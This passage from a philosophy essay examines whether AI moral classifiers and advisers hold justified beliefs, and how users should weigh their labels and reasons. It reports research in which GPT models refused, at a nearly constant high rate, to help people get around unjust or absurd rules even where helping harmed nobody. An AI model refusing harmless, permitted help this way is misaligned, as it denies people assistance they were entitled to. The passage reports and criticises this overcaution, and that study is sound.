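Lazar reports a failure of this kind in existing models. He and two colleagues asked models for help getting around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules in cases where helping would harm nobody. The GPT models they tested refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not there was a good case for an exception. A value detector with this fault would treat the fact that an act breaks a rule as conclusive and miss whatever defeated the rule. Its developers could correct the fault by making it more reliable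 about exceptions, without settling whether it had justified beliefs.

Evidence about the detector's own mistakes is harder to handle. Ruth can follow Hutton's strategy and withhold belief when she feels indignant after a bad night. A detector could do the same if it could identify when it was likely to be wrong, but the poor self-assessments that Dillion and colleagues found suggest that current models may not be good at this. If a system ignores signs of its own errors, an internalist will say that its beliefs are unjustified and a reliabilist will say that they are less reliable than they could be, but both would recommend that the system take those signs into account.

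### Reasons that a user can examine

The plain adviser can tell Ruth that the manager humiliated Daniel for asking an honest question. If she was at the meeting, she can compare this with what she heard. If she agrees, she has her own reason to believe that the remark was wrong and no longer needs to rely on the adviser's track record. This is a considerable advantage, because it is hard to establish how accurate someone's moral judgments have been.

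It also gives her understanding. Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who believes that eating meat is wrong, but only because a trustworthy friend told her so. Hills thinks Eleanor may know that it is wrong without understanding why, so she is badly placed to explain her view to others or to judge similar cases. Ruth would be like Eleanor if she had only the classifier's label. If the manager then told her the system had malfunctioned, she might give up her belief, whereas someone who understood what was wrong with the remark would have good reason to keep it.

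But the adviser's reasons can help Ruth even if the adviser has no justified beliefs, because she can examine the argument herself, just as she could if she found it on a slip of paper. The adviser's verdict doesn't even have to be based on that argument, unless she wants to use it to predict what the adviser will say next time.

But Ruth does have to examine the argument, and people are easily impressed. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 US adults rate moral evaluations without knowing who or what had written them. Participants generally rated GPT-4's evaluations above those written by university students. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this preference to style. If Ruth accepts an explanation because it is well written, she is no better off than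 if she had trusted the label, and she may be more confident.
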